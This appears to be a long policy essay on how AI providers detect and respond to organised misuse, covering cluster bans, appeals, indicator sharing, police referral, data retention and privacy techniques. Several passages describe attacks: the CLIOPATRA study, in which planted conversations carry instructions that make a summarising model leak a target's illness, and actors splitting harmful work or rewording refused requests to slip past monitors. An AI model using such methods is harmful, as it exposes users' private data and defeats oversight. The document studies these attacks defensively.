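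A cluster ban can also affect a lot of harmless activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers developing software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons-development cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. This policy is reasonable if the same people control all the accounts, because they could otherwise move the weapons work to one of the other eight. It is much harder to defend if an account belongs to a colleague who only shares the office internet connection.

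Banning an account does not undo what its user has already built with the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account stopped further design work but did not affect the platform.

### Watching longer or acting now

Anthropic's preference for identifying the organisation before banning its accounts makes sense only if the delay produces a more effective ban. Suppose a campaign runs 40 accounts and investigators know of ten. If the provider bans those ten immediately and the operator replaces them in two days, the campaign loses a quarter of its capacity for two days, or half a day's output. If the provider instead waits five days while investigators find the other 30, then bans all 40 together, and the operator needs 20 days to rebuild, the campaign loses 20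 days' output.

Waiting looks much worse with other numbers. An operator who can rebuild in two days, as the one behind the covert research platform may have done, would lose only two days' output even from a complete ban. If the investigators already know all 40 accounts, watching for five days reveals no new ones and lets the campaign keep running.

Where a single answer could be dangerous, the provider can tighten the safeguards on that subject while continuing to watch everything else in the cluster. A refusal stops the request that caused the concern, but the safeguards may not stop the next one. When a group in Yemen was developing guided rockets, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. After a test firing that seems to have failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anyone watching such a group to learn more about it would have had very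 little time to react.

Before investigators start watching a campaign, they should agree on a date for the next decision, because otherwise they can keep putting it off to look for more accounts. They should also agree on events that would end the watching at once, such as a threat to a named person or an AI answer that gives substantial help with a weapon. While the provider watches, the campaign may be harming people who have no say in the decision to wait, such as scam victims.

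### Appeals

Appeals correct some mistakes, as Anthropic's reversals show. They are especially important after a cluster ban, which may include people no investigator considered individually.

Someone other than the original investigator should decide the appeal, based on evidence about that account. The appeal is not a safeguard if the reviewer only confirms that the account was in the cluster. The user needs enough information to respond, such as the rule the provider thinks they broke and the approximate dates. The provider can usually give this without revealing that a misspelt heading or a shared payment card linked the accounts. If the link is the only evidence, the provider should at least ask an open question such as "Where did you get this template?", so that a student who got it from a class handout could send the handout.

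Organised actors will appeal too, partly to find out how they were detected. Twelve appeals with the same unusual wording would be further evidence that the accounts are connected. The wording is weaker evidence if it comes from an online guide to getting accounts back.

After a successful appeal, the provider should re-examine the rest of the cluster. If three members prove that they got the template at a public workshop, the others may have attended it too but not appealed.

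Many people never appeal, so the provider also needs to review some bans on its own initiative. Suppose it has banned 10,000 accounts in clusters, and reviewers re-examine a random 400 of them and find 12 mistakes. That suggests about 300 wrongful bans in total, although the true number could plausibly be between 160 and 520.

### Sharing indicators with other companies

If one company bans a group, the group may move its work to another company. The covert research platform already had software to do this automatically. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation shows that a warning from one provider can help another, and such a warning doesn't have to include any conversations.

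| Indicator | What it reveals about a person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a technique | Nothing | Researchers may use the same technique |
| Fingerprint of a prompt template | Very little | Innocent users may have copied the template |
| Domain name | Often little | A new owner may have taken over the domain |
| Social media account | What the account shows publicly | Someone may have hijacked the account |
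| Network address | Perhaps a household or an employer | Customers of a VPN or reseller share addresses |
| Email address or payment card | Often a person's identity | The details may be stolen |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Two companies with the same template get the same code, so they can find a match without showing each other the template. Changing a single character produces a different code, so both companies first have to remove names, spaces and other small variations in the same way. Fingerprints protect long templates much better than they protect phone numbers or email addresses, because someone can calculate the codes for millions of likely numbers or addresses and see which one matches.

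The company that receives an indicator should treat a match as a lead and investigate it independently. It needs to know how confident the sender is, what kind of misuse the sender found, and when the indicator was last in use. A network address that a campaign used in May could belong to a family by July. If the recipient bans every match automatically, one company's mistake can lock an innocent person out of several services.

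The largest American developers have a formal channel for sharing some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement between Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats involving unauthorised access to models or their manipulation, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include profiling threat actors and improving detection. Because the companies are rivals, the Forum had to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

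According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards. The Forum calls the results promising but gives no figures on how much its members share or how often sharing helps. It plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

The covert research platform would fit the agreement well, because it was evading access controls and safeguards for sensitive biology. The harbour accounts would fit badly, because the agreement does not name influence operations and fake comments about a harbour would not count as a large-scale danger. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow to avoid sending members a lot of information they can't use. A provider that finds a propaganda campaign may therefore have to rely on direct contacts at other companies.

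The Paris Call, a declaration signed on 9 November 2026, is broader but less practical. Governments and companies commit to information sharing and early warning, and recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and other early signs of serious harm, including between AI companies. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It gives a provider with a list of suspicious domains no address to send it to, no common format and no legal protection. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

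Governments published the list of signatories while it was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch version lists nine of each. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are in both versions, and Amazon, Google and Meta are in neither.

### What banks learned about sharing and reporting

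McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains how American banks can share suspicions under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Financial institutions that register with the programme may tell one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. If they follow the rules, the law protects them from liability both for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. They may share personal details in real time, even if the recipient has no existing connection with the customer. They may also share attempted transactions, which are the nearest thing in banking to a refused request.

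In June 2026 the government clarified that the programme also covers suspected fraud. The U.S. Treasury's examples of what banks may share include network addresses, groups of accounts with similar identifying details, and logins from distant places. An AI provider could describe a cluster in similar terms without quoting any prompts.

The legal protection may be weaker than it looks. Daniel Stipano, a former official at a US banking regulator, cautioned in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the law protects sharing information about money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has tested it.

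Participation is also limited. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts just over 7,200 registered institutions, about 2% of the roughly 335,000 businesses and others that file reports with the bureau. Their share of banking activity is probably much higher, since Thomson Reuters found that a few large institutions file most of the reports on suspicious activity. Wide coverage may be easier to achieve among AI companies, because a handful of them serve most users. But legal permission alone does not make everybody share, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if they fear that sharing could expose them to penalties or help their competitors.

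Section 314(a) of the same law lets investigators send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search for matching accounts. In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,065 requests produced 64,259 matches, an average of about 60 each. A similar system would let an outside investigator ask AI providers about a particular domain or template without the providers handing over their records of refusals. It would need strict limits on who could ask, because a government could use it to look for its critics.

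Banks must also send the government suspicious activity reports, and the volume of these reports is a warning against having AI providers report every alarming request. Banks filed 4.3 million in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. In large districts, criminal investigators at the US tax authority download thousands of reports a month. One investigator, identified as Horton, complained: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." An article on Mondaq describes "defensive filing", in which banks report doubtful cases mainly because they fear criticism from their examiners.

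Only 11.7% of the investigations that the same authority opened in 2025 began with a report from a bank or another business, but 88.6% concerned somebody who appeared in at least one such report. Investigators therefore usually started from something else and had the reports available as background. Refused requests may well be similar, and more useful in an investigation that began with a tip than as the first sign of trouble. That is a reason for the provider to keep them in a searchable form, but not to send them all to the authorities.

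Banks seldom find out which of their reports were useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track this, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. Thomson Reuters warns that AI agents could sharply increase the number of filings before anyone has established whether the existing ones help. An AI provider that shares leads should ask each recipient whether they helped, even if the answer is one word.

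Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and some criminals avoid this by splitting a larger sum into smaller transactions, just as a user might split a forbidden task into harmless pieces. But many honest people also deposit amounts near $10,000. To discourage pointless reports, FinCEN's 2025 guidance states that a series of transactions near that amount does not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank knows or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the rule. AI providers could adopt the same principle and share a cluster only when they have some reason besides the refusals to suspect misuse.

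### When to tell the police

The best-known dispute about police referral concerned one person rather than a campaign. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself, and about 25 others were injured.

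OpenAI considered alerting the Canadian authorities in 2025 but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the user had opened a second account despite the ban, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the police published her name.

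In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that month, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A user who poses an imminent danger may never discuss a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT, so OpenAI would no longer expect all three. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company wrote, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

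CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argued that the gap between OpenAI's commitments and their implementation justified enforceable legal duties. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law. In April 2026, plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California over the attack (Urquhart, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*).

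If providers referred every violent conversation to the police, most referrals would involve people who would never attack anybody. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 20,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack somebody. A provider might refer 40 accounts under strict criteria, including two of the attackers, and 400 under looser criteria, including six. The looser criteria would therefore add four attackers and 356 people who would have hurt nobody. Many people would accept that exchange if the police responded with a careful conversation, but fewer would if armed officers arrived at night, and the provider can't control which happens.

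Most campaigns give the provider less reason to make an urgent referral. Fake comments and invented journalists rarely put anyone in immediate physical danger, and platforms or election authorities can often do more about them than the police. A referral makes sense when a campaign threatens identifiable people, when a crime such as extortion is under way, or when the provider has evidence that victims need and cannot get elsewhere. The provider should hand over only the evidence for that crime, not the history of everyone in the cluster.

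The AI company also has to choose which police to tell. The user behind the "cyber special operations" was associated with Chinese law enforcement, so a report to the local police would have gone to the campaign's own side. The authorities where the victims live are usually a better choice. If a campaign is tracking dissidents who live under the government responsible, there may be no safe authority to tell, and even warning the dissidents directly could put them at risk if the government reads their messages.

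## Protecting ordinary users' privacy

When a provider stores refused requests, most of the people who sent them have done nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, a million accounts received a refusal in one month, and 999,200 of them had no connection to any campaign. A provider can't compare refusals across accounts without keeping some of these people's requests, so it has to limit what it stores and who can read it.

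### What ordinary users stand to lose

People ask chatbots about illnesses, court cases and political views that they may not have mentioned to anyone else. Safeguards target the most sensitive of these subjects, so refused requests reveal more than a random sample of conversations. They might include a father asking which pills are lethal after finding his daughter's diary, or a woman asking how to get into the phone her husband uses to track her.

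Journalists, dissidents and researchers easily attract suspicion by mistake because they often hide their identities in the same ways as the actors a provider is looking for. Anthropic investigated one researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. This person connected through a rented server in the United States and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username, as a dissident hiding from the secret police might.

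Users who believe that a provider records and compares their refused requests may stop asking sensitive questions. This chilling effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record, but businesses provide some indirect evidence. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found Anthropic's most capable models difficult to use after Anthropic began keeping their conversations with those models for 30 days. Those businesses could negotiate, whereas a person with a question about an abortion or an asylum claim can only accept the terms or not ask.

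Some groups of users also face more false alarms than others. For example, small models often fail to cope with harmless requests in Hindi or Chinese, and these failures look like refusals. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations in English and 2% in Amharic. If the errors are independent, 39% of English speakers and 87% of Amharic speakers will have at least one false flag after 100 conversations. The provider could set a separate threshold for each language to equalise the error rates, but it would first need reviewers who read Amharic to check a sample.

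Stored conversations can also end up in a legal dispute unrelated to misuse. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. VentureBeat reported that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not customers whose requests OpenAI did not store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by proposing an "AI privilege", similar to the confidentiality of talking to a lawyer or doctor. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said the plaintiffs were still demanding data from the preceding months.

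Governments may want the data too. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lets the company share personal data with authorities, within the law, if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. A list of people whose requests a model had refused as political manipulation could be very useful to a government looking for its critics.

### How long the companies keep conversations

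The data retention rules for consumers appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Different retention periods apply to the companies' APIs. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, for instance, sets a 55-day period for the Gemini API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
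| Chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if a person has reviewed it |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in business products | 72 hours |
| Chat that broke the rules, or seemed to | No fixed period after a ban | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven | Up to three years if a person has reviewed it |
| API request | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days for the most capable models | 55 days |

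All three companies may keep data for longer to meet legal obligations or prevent abuse.

A thirty-day retention period would have been long enough to compare the refused plan against Sanae Takaichi with the status report that followed about two weeks later. But if the operator of a slower campaign deleted every conversation and returned after three months, the provider would have only the requests it had flagged or otherwise decided to keep.

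Anthropic's two-year retention period applies to any conversation that its automated systems flag as breaking the rules, so it also covers false alarms. If a classifier mistook a Dungeons & Dragons player's battle for a real threat, the company could keep the conversation for two years without anyone reading it.

Keeping classifier scores for seven years creates another problem, because a score can outlast its conversation by five years. Once the conversation is deleted, nobody can check whether a high score was a mistake. Anthropic could avoid this by deleting a score when a reviewer clears the conversation, and deleting the remaining scores together with the text.

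Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects users if a reviewer is careless or dishonest, but it also prevents investigators from using the reviewers' copies to link accounts.

### The dispute over zero data retention

When a customer has a zero data retention agreement, the model can still refuse a request and a classifier can still block it, but the provider keeps no text to compare with other requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

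Business customers have good reasons to want control over who stores and reads their data. Banks hold information that could move share prices, and law firms hold documents that even a court may not be entitled to see. A business that lets an AI company store such data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Many businesses also have rules about who may read certain material, so they want their own trained staff to review any alert.

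Anthropic nevertheless stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, a user might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If the system discards each version before the next arrives, it can't link them.

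In September, Anthropic cited the covert research platform to support the argument. The platform's scientists kept accessing Claude through zero data retention partners after the bans.

The case is good evidence that zero data retention can hinder an investigation, but this investigation was still possible because the platform's developers worked outside the protected service. The case cannot establish how many honest customers would have to give up confidentiality for each hidden operation that retention exposes.

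In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention and add a system called Private Safety Processing. A customer's conversations stay on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. A customer who appeals can show OpenAI the conversation.

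The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans and that outsiders could not yet check how it worked. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for some models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify those customers in writing, and its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag.

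Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, a change that Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed to pressure from businesses. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* warns that the company may withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

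Both designs work well when the customer is honest and someone else is misusing the account, such as a thief with a stolen access key, but they are weaker when the customer is the culprit. If the covert research platform had qualified for Anthropic's new system, the flags would have gone to the people running the platform. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of an alert, and could act on that. It is therefore very important under either design to check customers carefully before they qualify.

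It is also unclear how well either system could find a campaign spread across several customers. If the twelve harbour accounts belonged to twelve businesses, each business would see only one request for a comment. Someone would have to compare all twelve requests, and neither company explains in its announcement whether its system compares requests across customers.

### Small groups and small campaigns

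A provider can protect users by showing analysts only groups of users above a minimum size. A neighbour who sees that three people in one town asked about a rare disease may be able to name all of them, but a group of 5,000 people asking about diabetes reveals little about any one person.

Small campaigns look like small groups of ordinary people. If analysts could see only groups of at least 50 accounts, they would miss the 29-account operation that produced fake news in Bangladesh. They would also miss the other two influence operations for which Anthropic gives a number of accounts, since those used three and four. With a lower minimum, analysts would see more campaigns but also many innocent groups, as these invented figures illustrate.

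| Minimum size | Innocent groups under 50 accounts that analysts can see | Campaign with 29 accounts | Campaign with 12 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts | 0 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 25 accounts | 900 | Visible | Hidden |
| 10 accounts | 4,000 | Visible | Visible |

No minimum size resolves this conflict, but a provider can use a high minimum for statistics that it publishes or shows to many employees, and a low one, or none, for a few investigators looking for misuse. For example, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum when it searches for misuse. Privacy then depends mainly on who has access and what they are allowed to do.

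Even a high minimum number of accounts gives less protection than it seems to, because one person can open many. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how an outsider could exploit this. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations designed to resemble the target's. The group then reaches the minimum only if the target's conversation joins it. The attacker's conversations also contain instructions that lead the summarising model to disclose the target's illness.

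The study tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when the attack gave an answer. The model that checks summaries for private information failed to catch major leaks. When the system analysed 100,000 conversations, fewer were vulnerable on average, but the attacker's answers were just as reliable.

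Anthropic has some reason to trust the real system. An outside audit, which the company reported in August 2026, did not identify any users. That month, Anthropic also published group summaries from a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could plant conversations before reading the results. Kairouz also helped develop a competing method at Google, but the objection is sound because operators who control thousands of accounts already exist.

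### Differential privacy

The competing method uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The system adds random noise to its results so that they look much the same whether or not a particular person's data is included.

Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one account, and let M be the randomised calculation. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

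P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. If each account can add at most one to a count, a system can publish the count with noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero, and larger errors become rapidly less likely.

Suppose 29 accounts received a refusal for the same known template, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular journalist's account is among them. The observer may know everything about the other accounts.

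| ε | Range of the published count in 95% of cases | Highest possible estimate for the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 to 59 | 52% |
| 1 | 26 to 32 | 73% |
| 5 | 28.4 to 29.6 | 99% |

An ε of 0.1 protects the journalist well but makes the count almost useless, while an ε of 5 keeps the count precise but guarantees the journalist hardly any protection. A value around 1 would be a reasonable compromise if the provider published the count only once. The values add up over repeated releases, so a daily count with an ε of 0.1 reaches a total of 3 after 30 days. At that point the observer's estimate could rise to 95%.

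Finding a template that nobody knew about is harder, because its wording might identify someone. One solution is to publish a template only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. If ε is 1, each account uses one template, and the provider accepts a one-in-a-million chance of publishing a template that only one account used, the threshold is about 14. The template with 29 accounts would almost always pass, but the harbour template, with 12, would pass about 6% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 132, and both templates would almost certainly go unpublished.

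Differential privacy is even harder to apply to summaries in ordinary language, which is why Tamkin and colleagues did not use it for Clio. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does apply it. The system groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, then extracts keywords from each group and produces a summary, maintaining the privacy guarantee throughout. In Google's tests, an attempt to identify whose conversations it had used revealed little compared with the alternatives, and evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a method without the guarantee.

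Google has since used Urania for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of what people ask its image generator to do. The researchers could not look at users' images or conversations, so they relied on Urania's summaries. This method is well suited to viral trends, because thousands of people make similar requests and no single person matters to the result. It is much less suited to a campaign with a dozen accounts, where each account matters far more.

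Differential privacy also can't identify the accounts behind a count, because it is designed to keep any single account from noticeably affecting the results. A provider can use it to monitor weekly changes in refusals or share totals with another company, but needs a different kind of protection when investigating the 29 accounts.

### Pseudonyms and staged access

Investigators can do much of their work without knowing who anyone is. The provider can replace each account number with a pseudonym, such as a code computed from it with a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so an analyst can see that account 7F3A used the harbour template on Monday and again on Thursday. Only someone with the key can link the code back to the account.

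Changing the key every month would prevent analysts from following a user for years. It would also prevent them from recognising a campaign that returned after a break, unless someone approved a search across the two periods.

A pseudonym does not hide a user's identity if they typed their name into the conversation. Software can mask such details, and one model from OpenAI recognises eight categories, including people's names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. But masking can also remove evidence. If every name becomes "[person]", an analyst can't tell that ten accounts all asked for insults aimed at the same dissident. Giving each name its own code would preserve that connection without displaying the name.

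A provider can also compare texts without keeping them in readable form. Google reserves the right to create "anonymized shingles" from requests to its frontier models on Google Cloud, while the logs stay inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. A shingle is a short run of consecutive words. A 200-word prompt contains 196 overlapping five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters only five of them, so two copies of a template remain easy to match, whereas the same edit would completely change a single fingerprint of the whole prompt. However, short runs can themselves contain private details, and someone could guess common phrases and check for them.

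Staff should see users' names and full conversations only after a decision that someone else can later review. Anthropic's rules for retained business data partly follow this principle. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

For the harbour accounts, an investigator would first see a summary of the shared template and twelve pseudonyms. An investigator who still suspected a campaign would write down the reason and ask to read the refused requests with the names masked. If the requests supported the suspicion, a second employee would decide whether to reveal the account holders. Each stage would rule out most of the innocent groups before anyone learned who was in them.

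This procedure takes time, which could be dangerous if a user is planning an attack for the same evening. The provider can allow an emergency exception as long as someone independent reviews every use of it the next day. The access log also protects users only if someone reads it. Otherwise, an employee could look up a former partner 15 times without anyone noticing, even though the log recorded each search.

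Hardware can enforce some of these rules. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses confidential computing, in which a protected part of a processor handles data that the computer's operator cannot read. The user's device can also verify which program is running there. Tetali acknowledges that it makes appeals, incidents and software updates harder to handle. An employee who can't see a conversation can't easily explain to its author why the system flagged it.

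### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers pseudonymous records as well as named ones, because the provider can still link them to a person. Several GDPR rules affect how a provider can compare refused requests.

Purpose limitation means that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Google and OpenAI tell users that they process conversations to prevent abuse, so anyone who has read their policies should expect them to look for campaigns. Other uses are more doubtful. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out. The clause limits this to purposes such as detecting harmful content and advancing safety research, but a mistaken flag can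 still override the user's decision to opt out.

Storage limitation means keeping identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires. A company doesn't always have to state a number of days and may instead explain how it decides when to delete the data. OpenAI does this for banned accounts, listing factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of unauthorised disclosure. Users can't work out from such a list when a particular conversation will be deleted.

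A company also needs a legal basis for processing the data. Asking for consent would make little sense, since a campaign's operators could refuse. Google relies instead on legitimate interests, which it says include reviewing suspicious activity. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and users' rights must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, applied this test to AI in a December 2024 opinion and accepted that developing a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour can be a legitimate interest. But companies still have to consider less intrusive methods and what users could reasonably expect.

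Users can object to processing done on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It would often have such reasons when it suspects a campaign, but probably not for a novelist whose case it closed a year ago.

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about political opinions and health. A legitimate interest alone is not enough to process this information, and the GDPR's exceptions do not generally permit processing it to detect misuse of a service. A provider that sorts refused requests by political view may therefore need a basis in a specific law. This is a strong reason to group requests by template or by how an operation works, rather than by the opinion they express.

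The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot account could qualify for somebody whose business depends on it, though it may not for a casual user. Where an exception permits such a decision, people can usually demand human review and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a provider might not escape the rule by having an employee approve every ban that its ranking system recommends.

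The United States has no general federal privacy law with equivalent rules. A company usually doesn't need a legal basis to process data, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against one that deceives customers about what it does with their data. Promises in privacy policies and contracts therefore matter more than they do in Europe. Some states add their own rights. Californians, for example, can ask many companies to delete their data, but a company may keep what it reasonably needs for security. Federal law also requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even under zero data retention.

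### People who never chose the provider

Some of the messages an investigator reads may come from people who have never knowingly used the provider's model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed their users' conversations to Claude. Many of these conversations came through services, popular in the United States and Europe, that let developers switch between models. The conversations were in at least a dozen languages and contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people.

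These people thought they were talking to a different company's model. One engineer, using what appeared to be Kimi to build software for a large Chinese state-owned company, revealed internal code and working passwords from several businesses. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek documents describing an AI programme's specifications and strategic aims, and DeepSeek forwarded the documents to Claude. Neither person had a chance to read Anthropic's privacy policy or object to its terms.

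Some people whose privacy was at risk had not used a chatbot at all. One of Moonshot's customers uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu. An investigator who opened that conversation to study Moonshot's methods would also learn about the person's movements, as would anyone who later gained access to the investigator's files.

Anthropic criticises the three companies, probably rightly, for exposing this information. But Anthropic could describe the conversations only because it had examined them itself. Some examination was justified, because Anthropic needed it to show that the accounts were relaying other people's requests. Reading all 400,000 of Xiaomi's requests would be much harder to justify.

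Investigators can often prove that a relay exists from technical traces, such as an identical instruction added to every request, and then read a small sample of messages with the names masked. They should store these traces separately from users' messages because they need the traces for much longer. If they find a working password, they should have someone warn its owner without passing on the rest of the conversation.

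The ban can also harm these people. When Anthropic closes a relay, the people using it may not know why their requests have stopped working, and they have no Anthropic account through which to appeal.

### Deciding whether a measure goes too far

A reviewer can ask whether a proposed measure would find campaigns, whether a less intrusive one would find almost as many, and whether finding the additional campaigns is worth the additional loss of privacy. The first two questions concern necessity and the third concerns proportionality. These questions are easier to answer by comparing specific proposals than by debating privacy and safety in general.

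Suppose a provider keeps the text of refused requests for 30 days. One team wants to keep it for two years. Another suggests deleting it after 30 days but keeping scrambled shingles and pseudonyms for a year. The reviewer tests each proposal on 20 past campaigns that the provider learned about from outside tips. The results below are invented.

| Proposal | Campaigns it would have found | Readable refused requests in storage |
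|---|---|---|
| Text for 30 days | 12 of 20 | One month's, from about a million accounts |
| Text for 30 days, shingles and pseudonyms for a year | 15 of 20 | One month's, from about a million accounts |
| Text for two years | 16 of 20 | 24 months', with about a million accounts in each |

Using the shingles would reveal three more campaigns without adding any readable text, although keeping pseudonymous records for a year is still an intrusion. Keeping the text for two years would reveal only one more, and the provider would hold 24 months of sensitive requests instead of one. If the extra campaign had spread spam, the reviewer should reject the longer period. If it had involved a dangerous virus, the reviewer might approve two years for refused biology requests while keeping the 30-day limit for questions about health, law and politics.

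The reviewer should also ask whom the errors would affect, because a measure with an acceptable overall error rate may still be unacceptable if most errors affect Amharic speakers or journalists. Because 20 campaigns are a small sample, any approval should expire after a year unless the team can show which campaigns the additional data helped to find.

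## How organised actors adapt, and how to measure what is still caught

Organised actors change their methods when a refusal or a ban blocks them, so the campaigns a provider caught last year can be a poor guide to next year's. Some changes make a campaign harder to recognise, and others move it where the provider can't see it. The provider therefore has to keep estimating what it misses as well as counting what it catches.

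### How actors respond to refusals and bans

The easiest response to a refusal is to ask for the same thing in more neutral terms, as the actors in the Central African and Malaysian cases did. An actor can also avoid refusals from the start by splitting harmful work into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor reading many separate requests helped, but that work split this way often still passed.

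After a ban, an actor needs another way in. The operator of the covert research platform was back within days, and Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts. Other actors buy access from a reseller or use stolen keys. According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used only stolen keys to attack European parties, media and think tanks for a month in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. These requests were mixed in with the key owners' own, so any refusals would have appeared in the owners' records.

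Some actors use several companies' models at once. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another developer to suggest replies to its paid workers, and an image model for the profile pictures. None of these developers could see the whole scheme in its own records. A Chinese actor who used Claude to build software for electronic warfare also ran a model on an internal network, where no provider could see it.

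| Adaptation | What the provider loses | What may still reveal the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Later refusals | The refused first version, if the provider kept it |
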